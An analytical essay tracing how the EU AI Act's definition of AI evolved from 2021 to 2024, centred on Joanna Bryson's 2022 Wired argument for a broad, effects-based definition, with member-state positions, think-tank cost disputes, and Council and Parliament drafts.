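# Joanna Bryson's 2022 Wired essay and the EU AI Act's definition of AI

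## The first definition and the attempt to narrow it, April 2021 to early 2022

On 2 March 2022 Wired published "Europe Is in Danger of Using the Wrong Definition of AI", an essay by Joanna Bryson, Professor of Ethics and Technology at the Hertie School in Berlin. Bryson argued that the European Union's planned law on artificial intelligence should define AI broadly, because a system's effects on people matter more than how it works.

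The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act (formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) on 21 April 2021. The Act has been in force since 1 August 2024. In March 2022 it was still a draft, and the member states had already spent months on the question of which software counts as an AI system, which has to be settled before the law's other questions.

### What the Act does, and to which software

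The Act sorts AI systems by their use. Malgieri and Tiani (2021), in *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act*, count four levels of risk. The Act bans uses at the highest level, such as scoring people on their social behaviour and then treating them worse in unrelated parts of life. High-risk systems form the second level and carry most of the duties. An annex lists the areas they cover, including school admissions, hiring, credit scoring, public benefits, policing, border control and the courts. Anyone who puts a high-risk system on the market must manage its risks, check the data behind it, document how it works, and build in logging and human oversight. They must also take it through a formal check, called a conformity assessment, before it goes on the market. Systems at the third level carry only a duty of openness, for instance to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot or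 watching a generated video. Most systems fall into the fourth level and get no new duties. The 2021 draft set the highest fines at €30 million or, for companies, 6% of worldwide annual turnover if that was more, according to *Council Publishes Proposed Amendments to Draft AI Regulation*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald.

All of these rules apply to "AI systems" and to nothing else. Take a town hall that runs a program to decide who gets housing benefit. If the program meets the definition, it is a high-risk system and the full list of duties applies. If it doesn't, the Act's rules for AI systems have no hold on it, however much the decision matters to the applicant. (Other laws, such as the EU's data protection rules, still apply.)

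The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both approve the Commission's proposals before they become law. Member states take turns holding the Council's presidency for six months. Portugal held it in the first half of 2021, Slovenia in the second half, and France from January 2022. The country holding the presidency chairs the Council, gathers comments from the governments, and circulates redrafts (compromise texts) until the Council has a common position (its general approach). Parliament develops its own position. Negotiators from both then settle the final wording with the Commission in closed meetings (the trilogue). In December 2021 Parliament had only just appointed its two lead negotiators, as Malgieri and Tiani noted, so the early fight over the definition took place almost entirely inside the Council.

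### Rules, statistics and machine learning

That fight was largely about technique, and three kinds of technique matter for it.

With hand-written rules, a person decides in advance what the program should do in each case. A school's spreadsheet that checks whether an applicant's postcode lies in the catchment area works this way. Hand-written rules can also handle much harder tasks, in programs called expert systems. *The legal concept of artificial intelligence* (Trincado Castán, 2024) gives the example of MYCIN, a program from 1972 that used rules taken from doctors to diagnose illness from blood tests, about as accurately as the doctors or better.

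Statistical methods estimate a relationship from figures. An estate agent, for example, can use past sales to calculate how much each extra square metre adds to a house's price on average. This is linear regression, and people did it with pencil and paper long before they had computers.

In machine learning, developers fit a system to data instead of writing its rules by hand. For example, they train a spam filter on many emails, some of them marked as spam, and the training sets how much weight the filter gives each word. "Click" is an unsurprising sign of spam, but the filter may also give weight to "will" or "visit", and Trincado Castán points out that there may be no explanation for why.

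Machine learning and statistics are hard to separate. Regression also fits a model to data, and machine learning textbooks often start with it. A law that covers machine learning but leaves out "mere statistics" would need a distinction that isn't standard in the field.

### The Commission's definition of April 2021

The Commission avoided drawing that line. Article 3(1) of its proposal set two conditions. An AI system was software that its makers had developed with at least one technique from a list, Annex I, and it could generate outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans had set. (The second condition followed a description of AI that the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, had agreed in 2019.)

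Annex I had three groups:

- (a) machine learning, including supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning, and deep learning
- (b) logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which work from facts and rules that people have encoded: expert systems belong here, and so do programs that draw conclusions from a knowledge base
- (c) statistical approaches, together with methods for search and optimisation and Bayesian estimation (a way of updating probabilities as evidence comes in)

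The postcode check, the house price estimate and the spam filter arguably all qualify. The Commission could amend the list without a new law, to keep up with the technology.

The Commission said it wanted the definition to be as technology neutral as possible. Technology neutrality is the principle that a law should regulate effects and uses rather than particular techniques. A list of techniques is consistent with this principle only because the list is so long. If it includes nearly every technique, who has duties depends on the list of high-risk uses.

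### The case for a narrower definition

As early as May 2021, *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* objected that the annex classed almost all existing and future software as "AI".

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank with offices in Washington and Brussels, made the argument at length on 1 December 2021 in *More Than Meets The AI*. Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021) called the condition about outputs "almost meaningless", since only software that has no human designer or produces nothing could fail it. That left only the annex to narrow the definition, and they thought it did not narrow it at all. They wrote that all software is in some sense logic-based, and that group (c) covered even a basic linear regression.

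Barczentewicz and Mueller were worried about cost. A company without a quality management system would have to build one before it could sell a high-risk product, and Mueller had earlier estimated that this could cost up to €400,000. The think tank had put the cost to the European economy at more than €30 billion over five years. The Commission and several academics disputed that total, arguing that only about a tenth of AI systems would be high-risk. One of the replies that the report cites is a working paper by Meeri Haataja and Bryson. Barczentewicz and Mueller answered that nobody could know the share while the definitions were so loose, and quoted the Commission's own supporting study, which described the true proportion as unknown.

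They gave five examples of simple software that would count as high-risk. The best is a school that uses an Excel macro to check postcodes against its catchment area. The draft listed systems for "determining access" to schools as high-risk, so the macro would have had to meet requirements such as risk management and logging. A jobs website that warns applicants who lack a required licence probably fits too, because the draft named the screening of applications. The other three are harder to accept. A tool that helps bank staff find a caller's file does not assess creditworthiness, which was what the draft's entry on lending covered. A chatbot that helps citizens find their way around a government website does not decide whether they get a benefit. The last example combined a congestion charge with traffic lights, and the draft's entry on road traffic covered only safety components, which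 might include the lights but not the charge. So the definition did cover trivial software, but the draft imposed heavy duties on that software only when it did one of the listed jobs.

The report suggested that lawmakers could either drop groups (b) and (c) and keep only machine learning whose outputs people cannot trace, or define AI by its capabilities and drop the list of techniques altogether. It acknowledged that the first option would penalise accurate systems for being opaque.

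### What the governments asked for

Many governments had reached similar conclusions by then. The Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a table from 18 November, collects written comments from 17 member states, with some entries blacked out. In the published comments, no government defends the Commission's wording as it stood, but they disagree a good deal about how to change it.

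Estonia wanted the narrowest definition, covering only the more complicated uses of machine learning and deep learning. France suggested deleting group (b), the rules and expert systems, or at least deleting it for products that already had their own safety laws. Poland wanted to remove statistical techniques. Denmark and Sweden found both (b) and (c) too broad. Denmark proposed requiring an AI system to operate "with a level of autonomy" and asked for a sentence in the law to make clear that software that merely applies codified rules is not AI.

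The Czech government wanted to exclude "simple" systems with fixed algorithms, along with linear and other regressions, because it thought they posed less risk. But it proposed replacement text, from an expert group that had advised the Commission, under which AI systems can "either use symbolic rules or learn a numeric model". That wording would again cover systems with hand-written rules.

Portugal preferred an older formula about "intelligent behaviour", and Austria complained that the new definition lacked it. Portugal also pointed out that the definition was circular, because the annex was supposed to list AI techniques but the draft defined AI as whatever used the techniques in the annex. Slovakia asked for one real example of an AI system built with group (c) techniques alone, and doubted that any existed. Belgium noted that randomised controlled trials, the standard way to test a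 medicine, are a statistical approach too. The Netherlands worried less about the definition by itself than about combining a broad definition with broadly drawn high-risk areas. Spain narrowed the definition by adding autonomy as a condition, but widened it by replacing "software" with "machine-based system" and proposing a fourth group of techniques, for systems that negotiate or cooperate with each other.

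These governments would also use the systems in question. Denmark objected that the entry on public benefits would probably make most existing AI systems in its public sector high-risk. Sweden worried about the effect on police databases that run on "defined and unchanging algorithms". Their arguments may still be right, and a duty to document every spreadsheet would burden a small municipality. But the systems they most wanted to exempt were sometimes the ones the state uses to make decisions about its citizens.

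### The Slovenian text of 29 November 2021

Slovenia's presidency then circulated the first compromise text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). It covered only the opening articles and the first three annexes. In place of the Commission's sentence it put a definition with three parts. An AI system:

1. receives data and inputs from machines, people or both;
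2. infers how to achieve objectives that humans have set, "using learning, reasoning or modelling", by means of the techniques in Annex I;
3. generates content, predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence its surroundings.

The second part is new. The presidency said it wanted to keep out "more traditional software systems" that people do not normally regard as AI. It also changed recital 6 to distinguish AI from "more classic software systems and programming". Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before a law's articles. They guide how courts and officials read the articles but create no duties themselves.

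The sources seem to conflict on whether the annex changed. In a progress report a week earlier, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), the Slovenian presidency said it had "refined" the list of techniques. But lawyers at McCann FitzGerald who reviewed the published compromise text found the techniques in Annex I unchanged, and reprinted all three groups.

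The Slovenian text did not restrict the Act to machine learning, because expert systems and statistical methods were still on the list. The new phrase seems to match the list group by group. Spain had described the three groups in its comments as learning, reasoning and modelling, and the definition now used the same three words. MYCIN counts as reasoning and a house price regression as modelling, so on a natural reading the definition still covers both.

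Only the words "infers how to achieve" could exclude a program. They would probably have excluded the school's postcode check, the best of the think tank's examples, because the person who wrote the formula had already worked out how to reach the goal and the spreadsheet only carries it out. A benefits program that applies several hundred if-then rules about income, rent and family size is harder to classify. One lawyer could call that reasoning with a knowledge base, which the annex covers, and another could call it classic programming, which the recital sets apart. The draft had no test for distinguishing the two.

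Other parts of the same text made the Act stricter by extending the ban on social scoring to private companies and adding insurance to the high-risk areas. The text also loosened the Act with a change that drew less attention at the time, under which general-purpose AI systems, which have no single intended use, would not trigger the Act's requirements by themselves.

### The protest

Campaigners objected before the text appeared. On 23 November AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that studies automated decisions, reported that the Council was about to narrow the definition, and issued a joint statement with the digital rights organisation Access Now the same day. In Access Now's *EU policy makers* (2021), the two groups argued that the impact of automated systems on people is what counts, "not the specific type of technology causing the impact". They pointed to software, much of it not machine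 learning, that public authorities already used to manage welfare payments and training for the unemployed, and that companies used to score creditworthiness. They demanded that the definition cover "every highly consequential, software-based automated system".

They also argued that a loophole for simple systems would discourage innovation by steering customers away from the advanced systems that the EU said it wanted to promote. Suppose two firms sell software for sorting job applications, one using hand-written rules and the other using machine learning. If the law covers only the second, a customer can avoid its duties by buying the first, even if it treats applicants worse. If the think tank's cost figures are anywhere near right, the problem is worse, because customers have more reason to use the loophole when compliance is expensive.

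The statement went too far in warning of a law restricted to "Machine Learning and other advanced techniques", since the text that came out six days later kept rules and statistics on the list. The concern about rule-based systems was better founded, because the presidency had said it wanted to leave traditional software out.

The two camps were also closer on principle than their tone suggests. Barczentewicz and Mueller wrote that if unfair hiring is the problem, lawmakers should supervise hiring whether or not a firm uses AI. The campaigners started from nearly the same premise but concluded that the law should define AI as broadly as possible, while the think tank concluded that a law about AI should cover less.

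Legal scholars at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel criticised the recital. According to an announcement from LSTS, the university's research group on law, science, technology and society, Mireille Hildebrandt planned to argue at a webinar on 16 December that excluding "classic" software would be "a grave mistake". In her view, systems that make automated decisions fall under group (b) of the annex and should count as high-risk whenever their output may disadvantage, discriminate against or manipulate people. She considered the protection that data protection law gives in such cases both different and inadequate. Her objection points to an inconsistency in the Slovenian draft, whose recital excluded the kind of program that its annex still listed. Malgieri and Tiani, writing for the Brussels Privacy Hub at the same university, were less critical. They granted that the changes could bring developers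 more clarity and fewer burdens, but feared that they could gradually lead to gaps in protection.

France took over the presidency in January 2022 and turned to other parts of the law first. Its compromise text of 13 January, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), covered the requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 8 to 15 and the related paperwork. Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2022), a news report of 7 February, highlighted a French proposal to give users of high-risk systems information about how those systems work. The January text did not change Article 3(1), and the Slovenian wording was still under consideration when Bryson's essay came out in March.

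## Bryson's essay of March 2022 and the case against it

By the time Bryson wrote for Wired, she had been commenting on the EU's plans for AI for about three years. She has a doctorate from MIT (2001) in the engineering of real-time, human-like AI, and began to move towards policy around 2010, when British research funders invited her to a meeting on the ethics of robots. She answered the Commission's consultations on its expert group's ethics guidelines in 2019 and on the white paper that preceded the AI Act in 2020. In one of her answers she advised against wasting time on definitions. She wrote two papers on the Commission's draft of the Act with Meeri Haataja, who runs the Finnish software company Saidot.

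The following account of the essay relies on a short summary by the Hertie School and a chapter by Bryson (2025), *From Definition to Regulation*. The chapter is based on a talk she gave in Trier in September 2024 and appears in *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights*, edited by Raue, von Ungern-Sternberg and colleagues (2025).

### A telephone argument

While the Commission was preparing its proposal, Michael Schönstein of the German labour ministry took Bryson's papers to the negotiations, and by her account Germany "basically backed" what she recommended. After the September 2021 election, which the chapter misdates to 2020, the liberal FDP took over digital policy in the new coalition. Bryson spent 90 minutes on the phone arguing about definitions with the head of digital policy, whom she does not name. He finally told her that he had studied computer science as an undergraduate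 and knew for a fact that machine learning was different from regular computer science. In the chapter, Bryson calls this "True, but not relevant."

Bryson was angry enough to email Angela Chen, an editor at Wired who had been asking her for articles. By Bryson's account, she "ranted", Chen fixed the text, and someone in marketing made up the title. The essay was about 800 words long.

This is one side of a quarrel, told more than two years later, and it contains other errors besides the election date. The chapter's footnote for the essay cites a different Wired piece, "One Day, AI Will Seem as Human as Anyone. What Then?", which Bryson's own list of articles (2022) dates to 26 June 2022. In the chapter, she also meets Haataja at about the time of the change of government, but the two had already published together in August 2021, before the vote. The official's reasons are known only from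 her paraphrase. They sound plausible, since several governments had drawn a similar line between AI and ordinary software in their written comments the previous November.

### The argument

Bryson calls the AI Act "beautifully boring" because, in her view, it mostly confirms that product law applies to digital products. A builder whose bridge has collapsed cannot escape responsibility by blaming the concrete supplier, and software companies should likewise answer for the ready-made code they build on. In *Reflections on the EU's AI Act*, written the same month as the essay, Haataja and Bryson (2022) asked lawmakers to state explicitly that all software is a manufactured product. On this view, the definition of AI determines who is responsible for which products, and it does not need to match what computer scientists find interesting.

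Bryson argues that a product deserves such attention because of its effect on people. If a bank refuses someone a loan, she writes, she doesn't care whether the decision system runs on "clockwork and hamsters". The applicant should get enough explanation to be sure that nobody violated their rights. Her second example comes from a panel where a Google employee claimed that only machine learning algorithms less than 12 months old were high-risk. Bryson answered that the riskiest AI so far had been about liking kittens. People had been clicking "like" on pictures for at least four years before Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that profiled voters from social media data, made the habit dangerous, so a regulator could not have judged that risk from the age of the technique.

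A definition of AI based on technique will therefore exempt systems that matter. In the essay, as the Hertie School quotes it, Bryson objected to restricting AI to "complex" machine learning or to reasoning "ordinarily understood" to be intelligent, and warned that this could leave a lack of oversight. If one lender uses a neural network and another uses twenty hand-written rules, only the first has duties under a "complex" test, though a rejected applicant is refused the loan either way.

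Defining AI by technique also gives companies a reason to choose their methods with the law in mind. Haataja and Bryson worried that if the list in Annex I were closed, a vendor could escape it by using a method not on it. They thought the last thing a legislator should want is to encourage "obscure or novel technology" where established and transparent methods are available. They wanted the annex labelled as indicative, so that any automated system with similar outcomes would count equally, and noted that the Council presidency's compromise text took the opposite approach.

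In the essay, Bryson proposed making the definition general. Her answer to the makers of simple systems, restated in the chapter, is that they have little to fear, because a company that has done the job simply should easily be able to defend itself in court against a charge of negligence. The owner of the neural network has more to explain than the owner of the twenty rules, who can print them out. Under a general definition, this gives companies a reason to prefer the rules wherever they work as well as the network.

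According to the Hertie School's summary of the essay, Bryson also warned that too broad a definition might miss important applications and lead companies and governments to choose "the second-best system. Or third." Yet the summary ends with her recommending a "simple, broad definition". A very broad definition could lead to worse choices if people gave up good software for something inferior that carried no legal duties, such as a paper procedure. But the warning fits a narrow definition at least as well, since that would open the loophole for simple systems that Access Now and AlgorithmWatch had described in November. A narrow definition also seems more likely to miss important applications. The summary may have reversed Bryson's warning, or the essay may have made a separate point about excessive breadth. It is unclear from the summary and the chapter which is right.

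### Her own definition

Bryson treats definitions as tools. People should pick the best one available for the communication task in front of them, and for the AI Act the task is to say which harms the EU forbids and where product liability matters most. (She is not attached to her own wording, and has since called the OECD's "great".)

Bryson draws on George Romanes's 1882 work on animal minds, which described intelligence as an animal's capacity to adjust its behaviour to changing conditions. She defines it as the computation of action from context, or more loosely, doing the right thing at the right time. Computation, for her, is a physical process that takes time, space and energy, so omniscience is impossible and AI has an environmental impact.

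"Artificial" means that someone made the thing intentionally, and for Bryson this brings responsibility. In her view, legal and moral responsibility for a manufactured product must always rest with human adults, and an AI system cannot be responsible for anything, even jointly with people.

The second half of this definition fits the purpose of the law well, but the first half excludes very little. The school's postcode spreadsheet takes an address as its context and computes an admission decision, and a thermostat would qualify too. Bryson can accept that, because she wants the list of sensitive uses to determine which systems the law regulates, but then it is not obvious why the law needs the word "AI" at all. Haataja and Bryson came close to this conclusion when they wrote that they would prefer proportionate transparency requirements for all software, whatever techniques it uses.

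### Ordinary software

The obvious objection to such a definition is that it covers software nobody is worried about. Barczentewicz and Mueller had already raised this objection to the Commission's wording, which was narrower than Bryson's.

Part of the reply is that meeting the definition imposes almost no duties by itself. Haataja and Bryson cite the Commission's estimate that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems would be high-risk, and add that, in their experience, organisations working in the listed areas rarely challenge the classification. The percentage is weaker support than it looks, because a broader definition can lower the share of high-risk systems while raising the number of systems with duties. Barczentewicz and Mueller had already objected that nobody could know the share under such a loose definition.

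For trivial software that does fall in a listed area, Haataja and Bryson relied on proportionality, the principle that the effort a law demands should match the risk. They pointed to a clause in the draft under which a system's intended purpose counts in judging whether it complies. They argued that small, lower-risk applications should need much less documentation. On that reading, a school might need to write only a page or two about its spreadsheet. They also wanted certification to serve as evidence of diligence without being compulsory.

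That was partly a description of the law they hoped for. The draft had fixed levels of risk, and a system in a listed area either was high-risk or wasn't. In the chapter, Bryson says the sliding scale was the one main recommendation from their first article that they had to repeat in a later one. The final Act kept the fixed levels, which she thinks software companies prefer because they want certainty about their obligations. So the complaint still has force for the simplest systems, but a more careful list of uses, or lighter duties, would answer it at least as well as a narrower definition.

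### What compliance would cost

In the chapter, Bryson recalls an American think tank claiming that the Act would cost "more like two million euro per company per year". She says Haataja calculated that the real figure was about €80,000 to €200,000, depending on the company. Neither number is reliable. The think tank was the Center for Data Innovation, whose own announcement gives its July 2021 figure as up to €400,000 for a small or mid-sized company with a high-risk system.

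The study behind the second number, *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, came out on 27 August 2021. It mostly explained and criticised two existing analyses rather than collecting new cost data. These were the Commission's impact assessment and an outside study that the Commission had ordered to support it. Haataja and Bryson looked at costs to single organisations and left costs to the wider economy for later. They warned readers to distinguish between the two sources because the Commission had left out some categories of cost that the outside study included, a difference they said the Center had missed.

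The cost figures that Haataja and Bryson set out in March 2022 again come from the Commission. They are far lower than those in the chapter, partly because most of them cover one system rather than a whole company. Haataja and Bryson found most of the figures reasonable and in line with their practical experience, but warned that costs could become disproportionate if the law required outside checks for many more systems.

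The Center took its larger numbers from the outside study. The study's lead authors, who work at the Brussels think tank CEPS, replied in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021). They had estimated that a new quality management system (the procedures by which a company controls how it designs, tests and monitors its products) would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. They suspected that the Center had reached €400,000 by adding the upper setup figure to the annual one.

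| Cost | Estimate | Who pays it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements for one high-risk system | €6,000–7,000 on a typical €170,000 project | The provider | Haataja and Bryson, from the Commission |
| Assessment by an outside body | €3,000–7,500 per system | Providers that need one and already have an audited quality management system | Haataja and Bryson, from the Commission |
| Human oversight | €5,000–8,000 a year | The organisation using the system | Haataja and Bryson, from the Commission |
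| A new quality management system | €193,000–330,000, then €71,400 a year | Providers of high-risk systems that have none | CEPS |

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that the Commission's cost estimate comes to 6–10 per cent of investment in a high-risk system, and the outside study's to as much as 17 per cent. CEPS pointed out that the full 17 per cent applied only to companies that did not already meet any of the requirements. The Center had apparently applied it to all AI investment to get its total of more than €30 billion, although the study assumed that only a tenth of systems would bear the cost.

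Most of the dispute is over whether companies already have a quality management system. Commission staff left it out of the impact assessment because most companies making AI had one, and said that including it would be "misleading", according to a Wired report excerpted in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). (ITIF is the Center's parent organisation.) Bryson argues similarly in the chapter that compliance should be free for a well-run company, which ought to be this diligent anyway. Mueller countered that if companies already do all this, "surely that undermines the need for the law in the first place", as he told Tech Monitor. A Commission spokesperson replied that people's safety and fundamental rights "cannot be left to the good will of companies". The spokesperson had the stronger argument, since a rule that costs careful companies nothing can still change what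 careless ones do.

Compliance costs are a more serious problem for Bryson when the software is simple. A company with a quality management system might pay €7,000 to bring a €170,000 recruitment tool into line, but a company without one could pay more for the new procedures than for the tool. A general definition adds makers of spreadsheets and online forms, who probably lack such a system more often than AI developers do. Intellera (2022), a consultancy that also built on the outside study, warned that high compliance costs could easily cripple small and medium-sized enterprises. Bryson seems to be right that simple systems are cheap to document and explain, but the fixed costs would still be a problem unless the duties were reduced for simpler products, as she and Haataja wanted.

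### Risks that come with the technique

Ten months after the essay, Patrick Grady, an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, attacked the broad definition in *The AI Act Should Be Technology Neutral* (2023), arguing that the draft violated the principle of technology neutrality. He reasoned that neutrality allows special rules for a technology with novel risks. In his view, only "uninterpretable" machine learning, whose workings people cannot follow, had such risks, so the Act should cover only that.

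Bryson uses much the same principle to reach the opposite conclusion. Grady asks why a process that uses AI should carry more duties than one that doesn't, while Bryson asks why either of two systems that make the same decision should be exempt.

Grady has a point about opacity, since a court can read twenty lending rules but may be unable to make sense of a neural network. But someone must have a duty to produce the rules, because a formula can be clear to the bank that wrote it and never be shown to the applicant. And if the duty is to explain a refusal, a bank using an opaque system will already find that harder, without a separate law. Haataja and Bryson expected good documentation to end the excuse that AI is "necessarily opaque".

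Ojanen's analysis of nine policy documents about the Act, including Grady's report, supports Bryson on the definition but not on everything else. In *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation* (2025), Ojanen found it unclear how a broad definition was supposed to violate neutrality. To Ojanen, Grady's proposal looked more like a call for technology-specific regulation, because it would force the law to discriminate between machine learning and symbolic (rule-based) reasoning.

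But Ojanen also thinks that departures from neutrality improved the Act. The main one concerns general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, which became widely known in late 2022. The final Act sets specific duties for their makers, with stricter ones for models presumed to pose systemic risk because their training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). That threshold depends on how much computing went into a model, not on how it is later used. Ojanen welcomes it because these models have no single intended use. Their risks can arise during development, before anyone uses them in hiring or lending, and larger models can behave in ways that their makers did not program or foresee. Ojanen argues that the Act would have been severely outdated without specific rules for them.

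France, Germany and Italy at first opposed the two-tier approach to regulating one kind of model. They too appealed to technology neutrality, saying that the Act regulated applications and "not the technology as such". Industry groups said much the same. Lobbyists had earlier used the same principle to ask for a law about one technique.

Bryson is closer to those governments here than one might expect. In the chapter she writes that general-purpose AI "got shoehorned into the Act in the mayhem of 2023", and that she had been thinking of generative models all along. She accepts that very large companies should bear the extra costs. Ojanen's case seems stronger on this point, because a rule based only on how a system is used is hard to apply before the system has a use. This weakens Bryson's claim that how a system works is irrelevant, but it does less damage to her view of the definition,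 since the lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models without restricting the Act to machine learning.

Generality has another drawback, which Bryson's chapter hardly discusses. Ojanen notes that technology-neutral laws tend to use vague terms, which reduces legal certainty and shifts decisions to standards bodies, agencies and courts. A small company that wants to know whether its form-processing software counts as AI may learn little from "the computation of action from context", and would have to look up the software's use on the list.

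### Reception

Bryson writes that many people thanked her for the essay, including some from the Parliament and the Commission, from the Greens and the centre-right EPP, and from Finland, Belgium and Slovenia, the country whose presidency had circulated the narrower text. She credits its publication in Wired, where everyone could read it. She gives no names and does not claim that the essay changed the wording of the Act, and the thanks do not show that it did. Civil society groups had been making much the same case since November 2021, so even a change she wanted would be hard to attribute to her 800-word essay.

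## How the OECD-based wording was adopted, 2022 to 2024

France completed the first full redraft of the AI Act on 17 June 2022, near the end of its presidency. The redraft kept Slovenia's definition of AI, based on learning, reasoning and modelling, along with the list of techniques in Annex I. Several governments complained that this definition was "too broad and ambiguous" and did not separate AI from conventional software. The Czech Republic took over the presidency in July and produced a new definition within three weeks.

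### The Czech redraft

The Czech text kept the basic concepts of the OECD's definition but limited them to systems developed through machine learning and "knowledge-based approaches", according to Agence Europe's July 2022 news report *Artificial intelligence, Czech Presidency of EU Council wants to review European Commission's powers*. The text therefore still named two of the annex's three groups.

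The Czech presidency also removed the Commission's power to update the definition by delegated act, which lets the Commission amend part of a law itself unless Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission could still specify the techniques through implementing acts, which need the backing of a committee of member state officials. In *The challenge of defining artificial intelligence in the EU AI Act*, Boone (2023) granted that the original power helped the law keep up with technology, but objected that it let the Commission change who the law covers without a full legislative debate.

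Slovenia, whose own presidency had first tried to exclude "traditional" software, disliked the new wording. In a discussion paper of 10 October, Slovenia (2022) argued that no list of techniques can define AI. It said a definition tied to machine learning would miss, for example, genetic algorithms, which repeatedly vary and select candidate solutions and can be just as unpredictable. Slovenia also said that a program that only follows rules written by people is still AI, "for example historically old experts systems", even if nobody wants to regulate it.

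Slovenia proposed defining AI in Article 3 and putting any exemptions in Article 2, which sets the law's scope. Its draft exempted a system if people had hard-coded its model before it went on the market and it produced only outputs that they had programmed in advance. The school's postcode spreadsheet would qualify. A benefits program with several hundred fixed rules probably would too, so the proposal would not have helped benefit claimants much. It would still have put the exemption in an article, with a test that a court could apply, but the Council kept the Czech structure.

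### The Council's general approach

After three more versions, the member states' ambassadors unanimously approved the text on 18 November. The Council adopted it as its general approach on 6 December 2022, as Pingen reported in *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023).

The Council of the European Union defined an AI system as one "designed to operate with elements of autonomy". The system "infers how to achieve a given set of objectives" from data and inputs that machines or people provide, "using machine learning and/or logic- and knowledge based approaches". It produces "system-generated outputs", such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions, that influence its surroundings. The Council said it made the change to have clear enough criteria "for distinguishing AI from more classical software systems".

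The definition was broader than it looked, because most of the statistical group in the deleted Annex I had moved to a new recital, 6a. The recital listed logistic regression, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation as examples of machine learning. Logistic regression is a long-established statistical method that turns a weighted sum of factors into a probability, such as the chance that a borrower will default. Trincado Castán thinks these methods would have counted only when developers used them to build a machine learning or knowledge-based system, but that limit is hard to apply if logistic regression is itself machine learning. A year earlier, the Czech government had asked for regressions to be excluded.

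The important change for rule-based software was a sentence in recital 6, under which a system is not AI if it "uses rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". (Natural persons are humans, as opposed to companies.) This excludes the postcode spreadsheet. Yet recital 6b listed expert systems as AI, although human experts usually write their rules too. The only difference the recital seems to give is that an expert system has an inference engine, a component that searches and combines the stored rules to reach new conclusions.

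Whether the benefits program counts as AI therefore depends on how its programmers organised the code, which is the kind of result Bryson had warned about in March. The program is AI if they put its rules in a knowledge base and let an engine combine them, but it probably isn't if they write the same rules as a fixed sequence of steps, even if every claimant gets the same decision either way.

Article 4 allowed the Commission to "specify the technical elements" of the two named approaches in implementing acts. The Commission could have used those acts to settle such cases with binding force, but not to add a third approach.

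The Council also narrowed the list of high-risk systems. A system in a listed area would be exempt from the high-risk requirements if its output was "purely accessory" to a decision and therefore unlikely to cause a significant risk. The employers' lobby BusinessEurope called the Council's work on the definition "highly positive" but still feared that the Act would hold back the use of AI in Europe.

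### The CEPS case for a broad definition

Early in 2023, while Parliament was still working on its position, Renda and Engler (2023) argued against the Council's text in *What's in a name?*, an explainer for CEPS. Part of their case is close to Bryson's. They wrote that a linear regression is as opaque as a neural network to an applicant who gets no explanation, and that documented cases of racial and gender bias in computer programs go back to the 1970s.

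They also pointed out that a trained model is easy to disguise as hand-written code. Suppose a bank trains a decision tree on its old loans, and a programmer copies the branches into ordinary if-then statements. Under the Council's recital, the program would still be AI because people did not define its rules by themselves, but an inspector could tell only by learning how the bank produced the rules.

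Another argument was that if a product combines machine learning with an expert system and the law covers only one of them, the provider has to separate the regulated part and assess it alone. This is an objection to a definition limited to machine learning, which is roughly how Renda and Engler read the Council's text, but it is weaker against the text itself, which named both approaches.

Under their own proposal, a "third way", the Act would define AI broadly, possibly in the OECD's words. A new AI Office would work with each sector's regulators to decide which techniques and applications are high-risk there. This resembles Slovenia's idea of separating what AI is from what the law covers. It could spare the school its paperwork without changing the definition. However, regulators would still consider technique at a later stage, and a lender with twenty hand-written rules might still escape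 if the banking regulator considered such rules harmless.

### Parliament drops the list

Some in Parliament also supported a narrow definition. A draft opinion from its Legal Affairs Committee, dated 2 March 2022, the day Wired published Bryson's essay, would have limited the definition of AI to machine learning and optimisation methods. The law would then not have covered expert systems. Parliament as a whole did not adopt this narrower definition.

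The European Parliament's position, adopted on 14 June 2023, defined an AI system as any "machine-based system" that works with "varying levels of autonomy" and can produce outputs in pursuit of "explicit or implicit objectives". National Law Review's *European Parliament Agrees on Position on the AI Act* described this definition as aligned with the OECD's, and Parliament gave that alignment as its aim in its version of recital 6. The definition named no techniques and did not require the system to infer anything. It also left content out of its examples of outputs, but text and image generators were still covered because the recital counted content as a prediction.

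Parliament said in its recital that the definition should rest on AI's "learning, reasoning or modelling capabilities", to distinguish it from simpler software. Trincado Castán points out that the article included none of these. That left only autonomy to make the distinction, and Parliament explained autonomy in the recital as some degree of independence from human control. A spreadsheet that fills in its own results arguably has that. Of the three institutions' texts, Parliament's came closest to what Bryson wanted.

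Bryson and Haataja reviewed the draft shortly before the June vote, after the two lead committees had approved it. In *The European Parliament's AI Regulation* (2023), they again asked for the "simplest, broadest definition possible", one that would cover Excel macros as well as large language models.

Most of Haataja and Bryson's criticism was about other parts of the draft that would affect who ended up with duties. An employer using high-risk hiring software would have to assess its effect on fundamental rights and consult workers' representatives. The two thought that consulting workers was excellent practice, but that such duties should apply to all hiring or none. If the duties apply only to hiring with AI, employers have a reason to pretend that their software isn't "intelligent", and heavier duties strengthen that reason, even though a broad definition makes the pretence harder.

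Haataja and Bryson were more worried by a new filter, under which a system in a listed area would be high-risk only if it posed a "significant risk of harm". The provider would judge this first. If it thought the risk was low, it could send the authorities a one-page notice and start selling, and the authorities would have three months to object. Haataja and Bryson said this left "considerable wiggle room" and almost made a joke of the effort to ensure that all AI in the EU is used responsibly.

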